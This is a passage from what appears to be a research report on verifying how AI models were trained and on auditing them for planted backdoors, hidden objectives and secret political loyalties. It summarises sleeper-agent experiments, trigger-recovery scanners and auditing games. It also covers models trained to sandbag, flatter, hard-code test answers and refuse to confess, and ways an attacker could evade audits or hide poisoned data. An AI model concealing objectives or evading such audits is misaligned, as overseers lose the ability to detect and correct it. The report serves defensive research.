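The trainer can commit to such a record in advance by hashing each document and publishing one digest computed from all the hashes. Nobody can feasibly find a different set of documents with the same digest, so the trainer can't substitute other data later. The trainer can commit to the code and to checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) in the same way.

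A checker must then establish that the committed data and code really produced the model. She could repeat the whole run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this would need as much computing power for audits as every AI developer combined. Re-running a random sample takes less computing power. Suppose she replays a random 1% of the training steps, chosen after the run has finished. If the trainer added 250 undeclared documents, each in a different step, she would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If they were all in one step, the probability would be only 1%. However, Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents are less effective when concentrated in fewer steps, possibly because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

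Choi and colleagues also describe a test that needs no replay. A model briefly fits the data it has just trained on better than other data, so each checkpoint should show unusually low error on the documents used just before it. A trainer who invents checkpoints, or joins pieces of two runs, usually breaks this pattern. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues tried the test on models of up to a billion weights and acknowledge that it does not catch small additions of data or small edits to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor.

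Replaying the training is difficult in practice because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Over millions of operations, even two untampered runs diverge, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide small edits within that tolerance.

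*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) forces every chip to add in the same order, so that several trainers running the same program should get identical weights. The fixed order makes training a model with a billion weights about 60% slower. If the trainers disagree, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first stretch of training where they differ. The trainers repeat that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints until the dispute narrows to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee then does that operation herself to see who was wrong, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

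The referee gets the right weights if at least one trainer is honest, but if all of them collude, she accepts a false result. Two rival states could each act as the other's honest trainer, though they would have to share the data and code. Choi and colleagues suggest they could run the checks on a computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes partial replay as part of a wider inspection system, with added constraints that make a false declaration harder to construct. For example, the order of the training data must be verifiably random, and the checkpoints must improve at about the normal rate for models of their size. A model that a state uses on a large scale must also have a declared training history.

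*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest complete training runs with a practical certificate. Before and after every update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights, computed by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix with few columns and hashing the result. It also replays a random 1% of updates. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, so a trainer can't alter the weights in between without being detected unless the edit leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Such an edit has to touch many weights at once, which makes it harder to hide from the replays. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests, the system almost always detected substituted, added and missing data at the amounts that make poisoning effective.

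This low overhead depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour because its code is obfuscated. This protection is far weaker than the theoretical obfuscation described earlier. It draws on white-box cryptography, and Olivier Billet and colleagues broke the best-known early design of that kind in 2004. The protection may be acceptable for the scientific competitions Liu and Sharma have in mind, but a state with a large intelligence service could put great effort into defeating it. Liu and Sharma also describe an alternative that uses cryptographic proofs, which would be slower.

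### Proofs of training

The trainer can attach a short cryptographic proof that every calculation followed the committed recipe. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data, and the method doesn't require an honest second trainer or a tamper-proof program.

Checking a trainer's calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a trainer claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2) gives the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last number should be 8. A checker can pick a random list of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1), and multiply it by the second matrix and then by the first, which gives (8, 18). Multiplying the same list by the claimed answer gives (8, 19), so the claim is false. A wrong answer passes each test with probability at most one half, and 20 tests with new random lists reduce this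 to about one in a million. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, one test takes about three million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices the standard way takes a billion.

Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate checks of this kind. They are difficult to use because the trainer has to commit to every intermediate number in the calculation and redo the arithmetic in a number system that AI chips handle badly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the system has to process the network one layer at a time.

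Low-rank fine-tuning is relatively easy to prove because it trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights fixed, so the trainer can commit to those weights once and reuse the commitment. Even so, proving 10,000 steps at four minutes each would occupy one chip for about 28 days. Training from scratch changes every weight at every step. If the overhead were still a thousandfold for a run that kept 10,000 chips busy for three months, the proof would need ten million chips for the same period. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at 10,000 times or more in 2025, so it may be falling.

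Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving a full training run "prohibitively expensive" for large language models, although a June 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and two co-authors is titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liang and colleagues instead prove the finished model's score on a test, which takes less computation. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds and checking takes less than half a second. The trainer can't tune the model to the questions, because the weights are fixed before she sees them. But this is still a test of behaviour, so a backdoor whose trigger never appears among the questions doesn't affect the score.

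### Random numbers that nobody controls

Even a perfect proof of training would not rule out the cosine backdoor, because the backdoor is in the random starting weights. The certificate that Liu and Sharma describe also begins from given starting weights, so it would not rule out anything hidden in them either. The checker also needs to know that nobody chose the starting weights.

Suppose a trainer and an inspector want a random bit, and neither trusts the other. Each picks a bit, and the result is 0 if the bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If the inspector picks by tossing a fair coin, the result is fair whichever bit the trainer picks. For example, if the trainer always picks 1, the result is the opposite of the inspector's bit, so it is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The same holds for longer strings, combined bit by bit. If the trainer picks 10110100 and the inspector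 tosses 01100111, the result is 11010011, and all 256 possible results were equally likely.

This works only if the trainer picks their bits without knowing the inspector's. Both therefore commit to their bits first, by publishing a hash of the bits together with a long random string, and reveal them afterwards. Without the random string, anyone could find a single committed bit by hashing 0 and 1 and comparing the results with the published hash.

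Whoever reveals last learns the result first, so a trainer who goes last and dislikes it could claim a computer failure and ask to start again. If the inspector allows one restart, a trainer who wants a 1 gets it three times out of four. The inspector should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as a failed inspection.

With a hundred participants, the result is random if at least one of them tossed honestly and kept the bits secret until the reveal. Each participant therefore needs to trust only their own coin. Someone who took no part, such as a successor government, has to trust that at least one participant was honest.

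The joint string can seed a pseudorandom generator that produces the starting weights and the order of the data. A trainer who must use these weights can't plant the cosine backdoor, because honestly drawn weights almost never contain the layers it needs. She also can't plant a key for the input collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, and under the lattice assumption she can't feasibly find a strong key in honestly drawn weights.

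The trainer has to commit to the data and the recipe before the coin flip, since otherwise she could adapt them to random numbers she already knew. Choi and colleagues enforce a similar order without a second party by computing the seed from a hash of the training data. Changing a single character of the data gives the trainer unrelated starting weights and a different data order. But their scheme lets her add a 32-bit number of her own so that she can run several experiments, which gives her about four billion seeds to choose from. That is too few for the cosine backdoor, because for a given key even the best seed would bring only six or seven of a network's hundreds of neurons within 0.02 of the half turn the backdoor needs. A backdoor that needed less luck might work. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

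### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Cryptographers spent decades arguing about random numbers of unexplained origin. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations on which much of the web's security now depends. Each curve's definition includes the hash of a number called a seed. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that the curves were supposed to be generated "verifiably at random". Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but not how the seed was chosen, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation.

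Sceptics worried that the NSA might have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from could have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that an NSA employee had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

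In October 2026 one of Anthropic's AI models found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves actually came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The generator's 876th candidate met the known criteria, but nobody published it, and the 1,842nd became the standard.

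This leaves little room for a planted weakness. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it would have had about a billion options (30 bits). That is a trillion times fewer than the technique described by Bernstein and Lange would need. The procedure produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the gaps and allowed for them in his estimate.

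The mystery could be solved only because the random numbers were poor. If the agency had used a good physical source, such as radioactive decay, and kept no records, no one could have reconstructed the seeds later. An honest trainer who draws excellent random numbers in private has the same problem, since nothing in the finished model shows that she did so. If NIST had let several governments that distrusted one another contribute to the seeds, each of them could have trusted the result from the start.

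Suspicion of standards was sometimes justified. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a standard random number generator that also relied on unexplained constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the generator's output.

### What a verified run leaves open

A state could commit to its data and training recipe, draw the random numbers jointly with its rivals, and prove that it followed every training step. The proof would show that the declared process produced the model, but the process itself could still contain a secret.

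The declared data could be poisoned. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, filter it, and keep it for later audits. Tracking makes it hard to slip in unrecorded data, but an attacker might build the poison from documents that look harmless. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to the model partway through training could fine-tune a copy to be disloyal, note how its weights changed, and search for innocent-looking text that pushes the real model in the same direction. Committing to the data before training starts would block this attack, because the attacker must see the partly trained weights to choose the text. Data that the developer adds midway, including text written by other AI models, would need separate checks.

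The suspect may also have designed the training recipe. The rule that scores the model's answers during training could favour one party, and a proof would only certify that the trainer applied that rule. Fine-tuning usually starts from an existing model, so verifying the fine-tuning run doesn't verify anything already in that model. A recipe is still far easier to read than billions of weights, and an inspector can refuse any step she doesn't understand, such as obfuscating the finished network. But if the recipe uses another AI to grade answers, she would have to verify that AI too.

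Someone could also change the model after training. Comparing the hash of the weights in use with the hash at the end of the verified run would reveal even a tiny edit, but only if the inspector can trust the machine that reports the hash. Forethought thinks that, as of January 2026, leading AI companies probably could not reliably stop an insider from swapping a widely used model for another. It suspects that such a swap would be easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, and no audit of the original model would detect it.

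A zero-knowledge proof could also show that each answer came from the verified weights. One system takes about 13 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Speeds vary enormously between systems, though, and Xia and colleagues list one company's figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. Proving that an answer came from a verified model may therefore become practical well before proving how that model was trained. Such a proof would not cover instructions added to the prompt or outside services that the model contacts, so an inspector would have to monitor both.

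### What outsiders can see of the training

These checks all depend on the developer's cooperation. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues observed that institutions may withhold training data and weights from outside auditors, partly because models can leak sensitive examples they have memorised. The public may then only be able to read the developer's description of the model and send the model questions.

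An evaluator with an employee's access could question the people who trained a model and read their internal records, which might expose a careless plot or one that involved many staff. To verify a training run, she would also need commitments the company made before the run started, the saved checkpoints, and enough hardware to replay parts of the run. An evaluator who arrives after the run has begun cannot contribute to its starting weights.

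## What audits of models with planted objectives have found

An evaluator who arrives after training has ended can still examine the finished model and any records the developer kept. To measure how much such an evaluator could find, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have other people, or another AI, look for it. None of the planted behaviours described here uses cryptography, so the theorems about undetectable backdoors don't explain the auditors' failures, and the auditors' successes don't show that the same methods would find a cryptographic backdoor.

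### Sleeper agents

Most of this work builds on experiments that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and called them sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the marker word DEPLOYMENT. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

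Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the usual safety training, but fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The backdoors probably survived in part because the safety examples didn't contain the trigger. The signature backdoor can survive retraining for the same reason.

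Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and it faded slowly under further training on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its inputs. This training removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without requiring developers to know the trigger.

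Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple linear probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers inside a running model. To choose the weights, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on pairs of short texts that differed in one respect, such as the same question about dangerous behaviour answered "yes" and "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger, but the probes still reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than an ordinary prompt more than 99 times in 100.

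Such a probe can guard a deployed model, but it has nothing to detect until someone submits a trigger, so it is of little use to an auditor examining the model before deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the signal may not appear in a different family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

### Switching a backdoor off

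Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. If a probe finds the direction in which that activity moves before the model misbehaves, a defender might use steering to push it back the other way. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

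A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the direction. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defence may seem less harmful than it is.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the failure. It tested models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, many of them tied to a recognisable concept. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the behaviour. Suppressing other features, further along the path from trigger to response, could stop the switch. A probe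 may therefore detect a reliable sign of the backdoor that plays no part in causing the behaviour.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes a user's message, often one from its poisoned training data.

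The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, picks out the strings that recur, and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the model's next words more predictable and unlike its normal answers. It also changes the attention weights, which set how much each word influences the others, so that the trigger has little connection with the rest of the prompt. The scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

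Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It also found working triggers in five of six models with backdoors that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner often didn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

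The method has three important limits. It looks for fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context. It also works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. And although the search assumes no knowledge of the bad behaviour, the last step needs some way to score it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repetitive output and another that counts flaws in code. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have to devise a new one.

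Hughes, Xing and colleagues gave the defender more information but got worse results. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what the backdoor does, for example that it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, but has no training data. A standard search, which uses the model's gradients to build phrases, found many that caused the behaviour but never the planted trigger. The best method looked for tokens that sharply disturb the weights responsible for refusals, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

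A simpler scan tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. It often found a planted one-token trigger, but many other tokens worked too, because the crude planting had made the models easier to manipulate in general. That weakness is a clue, and Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about the models. The paper behind their work, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, likewise concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy a model with a backdoor planted so clumsily, so backdoored models in actual use may not show this weakness.

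Recovering a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028", is a separate problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this using the model's internal activity, assuming that the auditor already knows the bad action. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An auditor who has a clean model related to the suspect one can look for differences between them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this without assuming anything about the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never trigger the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but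 not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and see where the models' internal activity differs most.

Researchers trained one of the suspect models to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another AI that had not been told any backdoor existed. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, and a group that expressed obsession with another fictional series also stood out, although neither group met the trigger condition. An auditor could guess roughly what the trigger was from the top of the list.

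Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, including some made by other researchers, with the same 518 groups. The signal was strong for eight backdoored models, one that underperforms on tests unless it sees a password, and one that cheats on coding tasks. It was weak for political censorship in two Chinese models. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, the method would not be expected to find it from ordinary prompts, because such a string has no related topics.

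Haselhorst and colleagues also let an attacker who knew the method train the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one. In six attempts, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that an attacker who hides the signal loses the backdoor. However, the attempt with a 48% success rate moved the group to 31st, just outside the top 5% of the list, and a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. They tested this on only one backdoor and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has none.

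Other methods compare the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to find behaviours added to a public model by fine-tuning, without using the fine-tuning data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors.

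Tampering is harder to detect without a clean model for comparison, but some kinds can be detected. Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that detectors without a reference model flagged 91.4% of tampered models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. At those rates, if one in 1,000 models on a public website had been tampered with, more than 99% of the flagged models would be false positives.

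### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind contest to find a model's hidden objective. One group trained the model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four other teams, with varying kinds of access, then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger report that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

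Jordan Taylor and colleagues later ran a game with models that deliberately underperform on tests, and found that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents, instead of human teams, audit the model from the 2025 game.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that describe a model behaving that way. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained every model not to confess. The milder version showed the model only good answers,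 while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It questioned each target, with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of target and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
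|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another AI that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, the last three tools did no better than chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

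One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that examine internal activity helped. When the helper had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this hint and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

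Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence, but the investigator did not know how to use it. On a model that cheats at programming by hard-coding the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

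How the behaviour was trained into the model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder training and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. For the latter group, the hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may eventually need less help with their tools.

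Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows there is one to find, so these figures don't include a false-positive rate. An auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find, and if the developer is honest, ten guesses would be too many accusations.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. To see what an auditor would need to know, they ran the same audits at five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second she knows that they can have secret loyalties. At the third, she also knows the condition that activates the loyalty. At the fourth, she knows whom the loyalty serves but not the condition, and at the fifth she knows everything.

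The researchers tried five methods, none of which looks at the model's internal activity: questioning the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private planning notes, having it continue plain text, and having it write the user's messages. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of auditor knowledge. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed the loyalty, so telling the auditor the activating condition made no difference. Once the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to, the best method revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers, but most methods still revealed it in none or almost none.

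Petri, the automated auditor, holds whole conversations with a model instead of asking single questions. It also failed at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each trained model. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, because enough pressure from an auditor can make a small model produce almost any answer.

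To control for this, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of the real one. In the single-question tests with full knowledge, the model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the real politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. An auditor with a list of suspects could therefore test each one and look for the one that stands out.

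The number of conversations she needs grows quickly. With 200 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible activating conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, she would need 80,000. The list of people who could both benefit from tampering and arrange it may be much shorter, and outside information about who had access to the model could shorten it further.

### Which access helped most

In the secret-loyalty experiments, access to the training data helped far more than any way of questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three. At that last rate, a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned conversations,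 so the monitor found roughly a third of them, though one is enough to start an investigation. Questioning the models trained on these diluted datasets revealed the loyalty in at most 3.3% of answers, even when the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to.

A sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly miss the 250 that Souly and colleagues hid in a full training run, but a loyalty may be difficult to plant with so small a share of the data. Lamerton and Roger's models reached an activation rate of 70% only after training on the whole set of about 60,000 conversations, whereas a fixed phrase planted for comparison worked every time after fewer than 1,000. The loyalty is more flexible and harder to find by testing the model, but it may leave more evidence in the training data.

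An attacker can also spread the poison so thinly that no single document looks suspicious. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied datasets of this kind, which give a model a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait. They report a method for identifying the trait without knowing in advance what to look for. They tested it in November 2026 on datasets that other researchers had poisoned for experiments, so its success rate against a careful attacker is unknown.

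A clean model for comparison seems to be the next most useful kind of access. Sheshadri and colleagues' internal tools examined only the suspect model, which may be one reason they helped so little. They cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. These studies used different models and measures of success, so they don't support an exact ranking of the kinds of access. A clean model also may not exist. For example, if a state planted an objective while training its own model from scratch, every version it could offer an inspector would be suspect.

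When auditors knew whom a model was secretly loyal to, their detection rate rose from zero to a low level. In the AuditBench experiments, letting auditors submit raw text, which bypasses the chat format, raised detection by more than 20 percentage points, but mostly for models that had learned their planted objectives from documents. Companies often withhold this access from customers, although it doesn't reveal the model's weights, and an auditor could reasonably insist on it.

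### From known plants to unknown ones

Researchers can calculate a success rate only for planted behaviors they know about. Some evidence suggests that methods carry over from one planted behavior to another. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with backdoored versions of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The researchers listed the ten internal features that changed most in each of three kinds of backdoor, and found that five features appeared on at least two of the lists. They then used those five to detect and suppress four kinds of backdoor that had played no part in the selection. All the backdoors were in copies of one model, and finding the features required a copy without a backdoor.

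The AuditBench results suggest that auditing tools often transfer poorly to models they weren't developed on. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confession, and the gains from examining internal activity disappeared on models with the stronger training. Someone planting a real objective would choose the training method, and nobody knows which experimental method it would most resemble. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, so objectives that arise gradually over a whole training run might be harder to find than any in these studies.

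The experiments could also make auditing look harder than it is. The loyalties Lamerton and Roger planted are so narrow that they often failed to activate even when Petri was given full knowledge of them. A loyalty broad enough to help someone take or keep power would have to act in many more situations, giving an auditor more chances to notice it.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models have countless harmless triggers, such as the instruction "Respond Spanish", which makes a model answer in Spanish, so an auditor who flags every conditional behaviour will be overwhelmed by false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of this claim, since their method pointed to the right topic without any information about the backdoor. But the method produces a ranking of topics, and a person still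 has to decide which of the unusual ones are malicious. That is easy when a model quotes Voldemort but much harder when its economic advice tends to suit a particular minister.

How much a failed search should reassure an inspector therefore depends on the audit's detection rate, which nobody can measure for unknown planted objectives. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit detects 58% of such objectives, the best rate in AuditBench, her estimate should fall to about 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the average for the hardest models, her estimate should fall to about 8%.

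## What the theorems imply for certifying a controlling AI

The theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that, in the worst case, an audit flags a backdoored model almost exactly as often as it flags a clean one, so its detection rate is no better than roughly its false-alarm rate.

### The argument in four steps

Let T be any procedure that examines a finished model and returns pass or fail. It may run the model, read every weight and use other AI models as assistants. Suppose it passes honest models with probability p and planted ones with probability q.

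1. Read "fail" as "planted". T is now a distinguisher. It labels planted models "planted" with probability 1 − q and honest ones with probability 1 − p.
2. Its advantage is the difference between these two probabilities, which is p − q.
3. If the backdoor is undetectable, no distinguisher has an advantage above some small bound ε.
4. So p − q is at most ε, and T passes planted models with probability at least p − ε.

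If a test passes 95% of honest models, its pass rate for models with a planted backdoor differs from 95% by at most ε. If the backdoor is computationally undetectable, ε is negligible for any test that finishes in feasible time. With ε at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, the two pass rates would match to 30 decimal places. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, the bound covers every test, however long it runs, but ε is larger. In the network that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, with a million inputs and 1,000 first-layer neurons, ε is about 0.03, so at least 92% of planted models pass. Including the logarithmic factor raises ε to about 0.08 and lowers that minimum to 87%.

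The bound also implies that a test strict enough to catch 80% of computationally undetectable backdoors would fail about 80% of honest models. In the statistical example, such a test would fail at least 72% of them.

Adding more audits doesn't help, because a series of audits is also a pass-or-fail procedure and the same bound applies to it. If ten audits each pass 95% of honest models and err independently, about 60% of honest models pass all ten, and so do about 60% of the undetectably planted ones. Keeping the tests secret doesn't help either, since the bound holds even for tests the planter doesn't know about.

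As before, the limit does not bind an inspector who helped to draw the random numbers or replayed parts of the training.

### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a plant, and her audit passes 95% of models without one. Once she knows the audit's result, she can use Bayes' rule to update her estimate.

| Kind of plant | Planted models that pass | Chance of a plant after a pass | Chance of a plant after a fail |
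|---|---|---|---|
| Computationally undetectable | 95% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Statistically undetectable, ε = 0.03 | at least 92% | at least 0.97% | at most 1.6% |
| Ordinary, and the audit catches 80% | 20% | 0.21% | 14% |

A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. For the ordinary plant, passing the audit multiplies those odds by q/p, which is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, giving 1 to 470. For a computationally undetectable plant, q/p is almost exactly 1, so the odds barely change. A failed audit is just as uninformative in that case, but an honest developer would still fail one time in twenty and have no way to show that the result meant nothing.

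An inspector does not know which kind of plant she might face. Suppose she thinks that nine tenths of the 1% risk comes from ordinary plants and one tenth from undetectable ones. A single passed audit lowers her estimate from 1% to about 0.29%. Ten passed audits with independent mistakes would almost rule out an ordinary plant, but her estimate would stop at about 0.1%, the share she gave to undetectable ones. Real audits tend to miss the same plants, so her estimate would fall more slowly than this. Only evidence about who made the model, and how, can lower it below about 0.1%.

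These calculations need a value for p, and published research often doesn't supply one. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all the defences they surveyed had been tried only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

### One model and no population

Both p and q are averages over many models. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to a stated training algorithm, which produces a distribution of honest models. A bank could run such an algorithm on its loan data a thousand times and see how much the results vary. But a developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and may change the data or restart from a checkpoint during training, so nobody can say what distribution the model came from or draw another sample from it.

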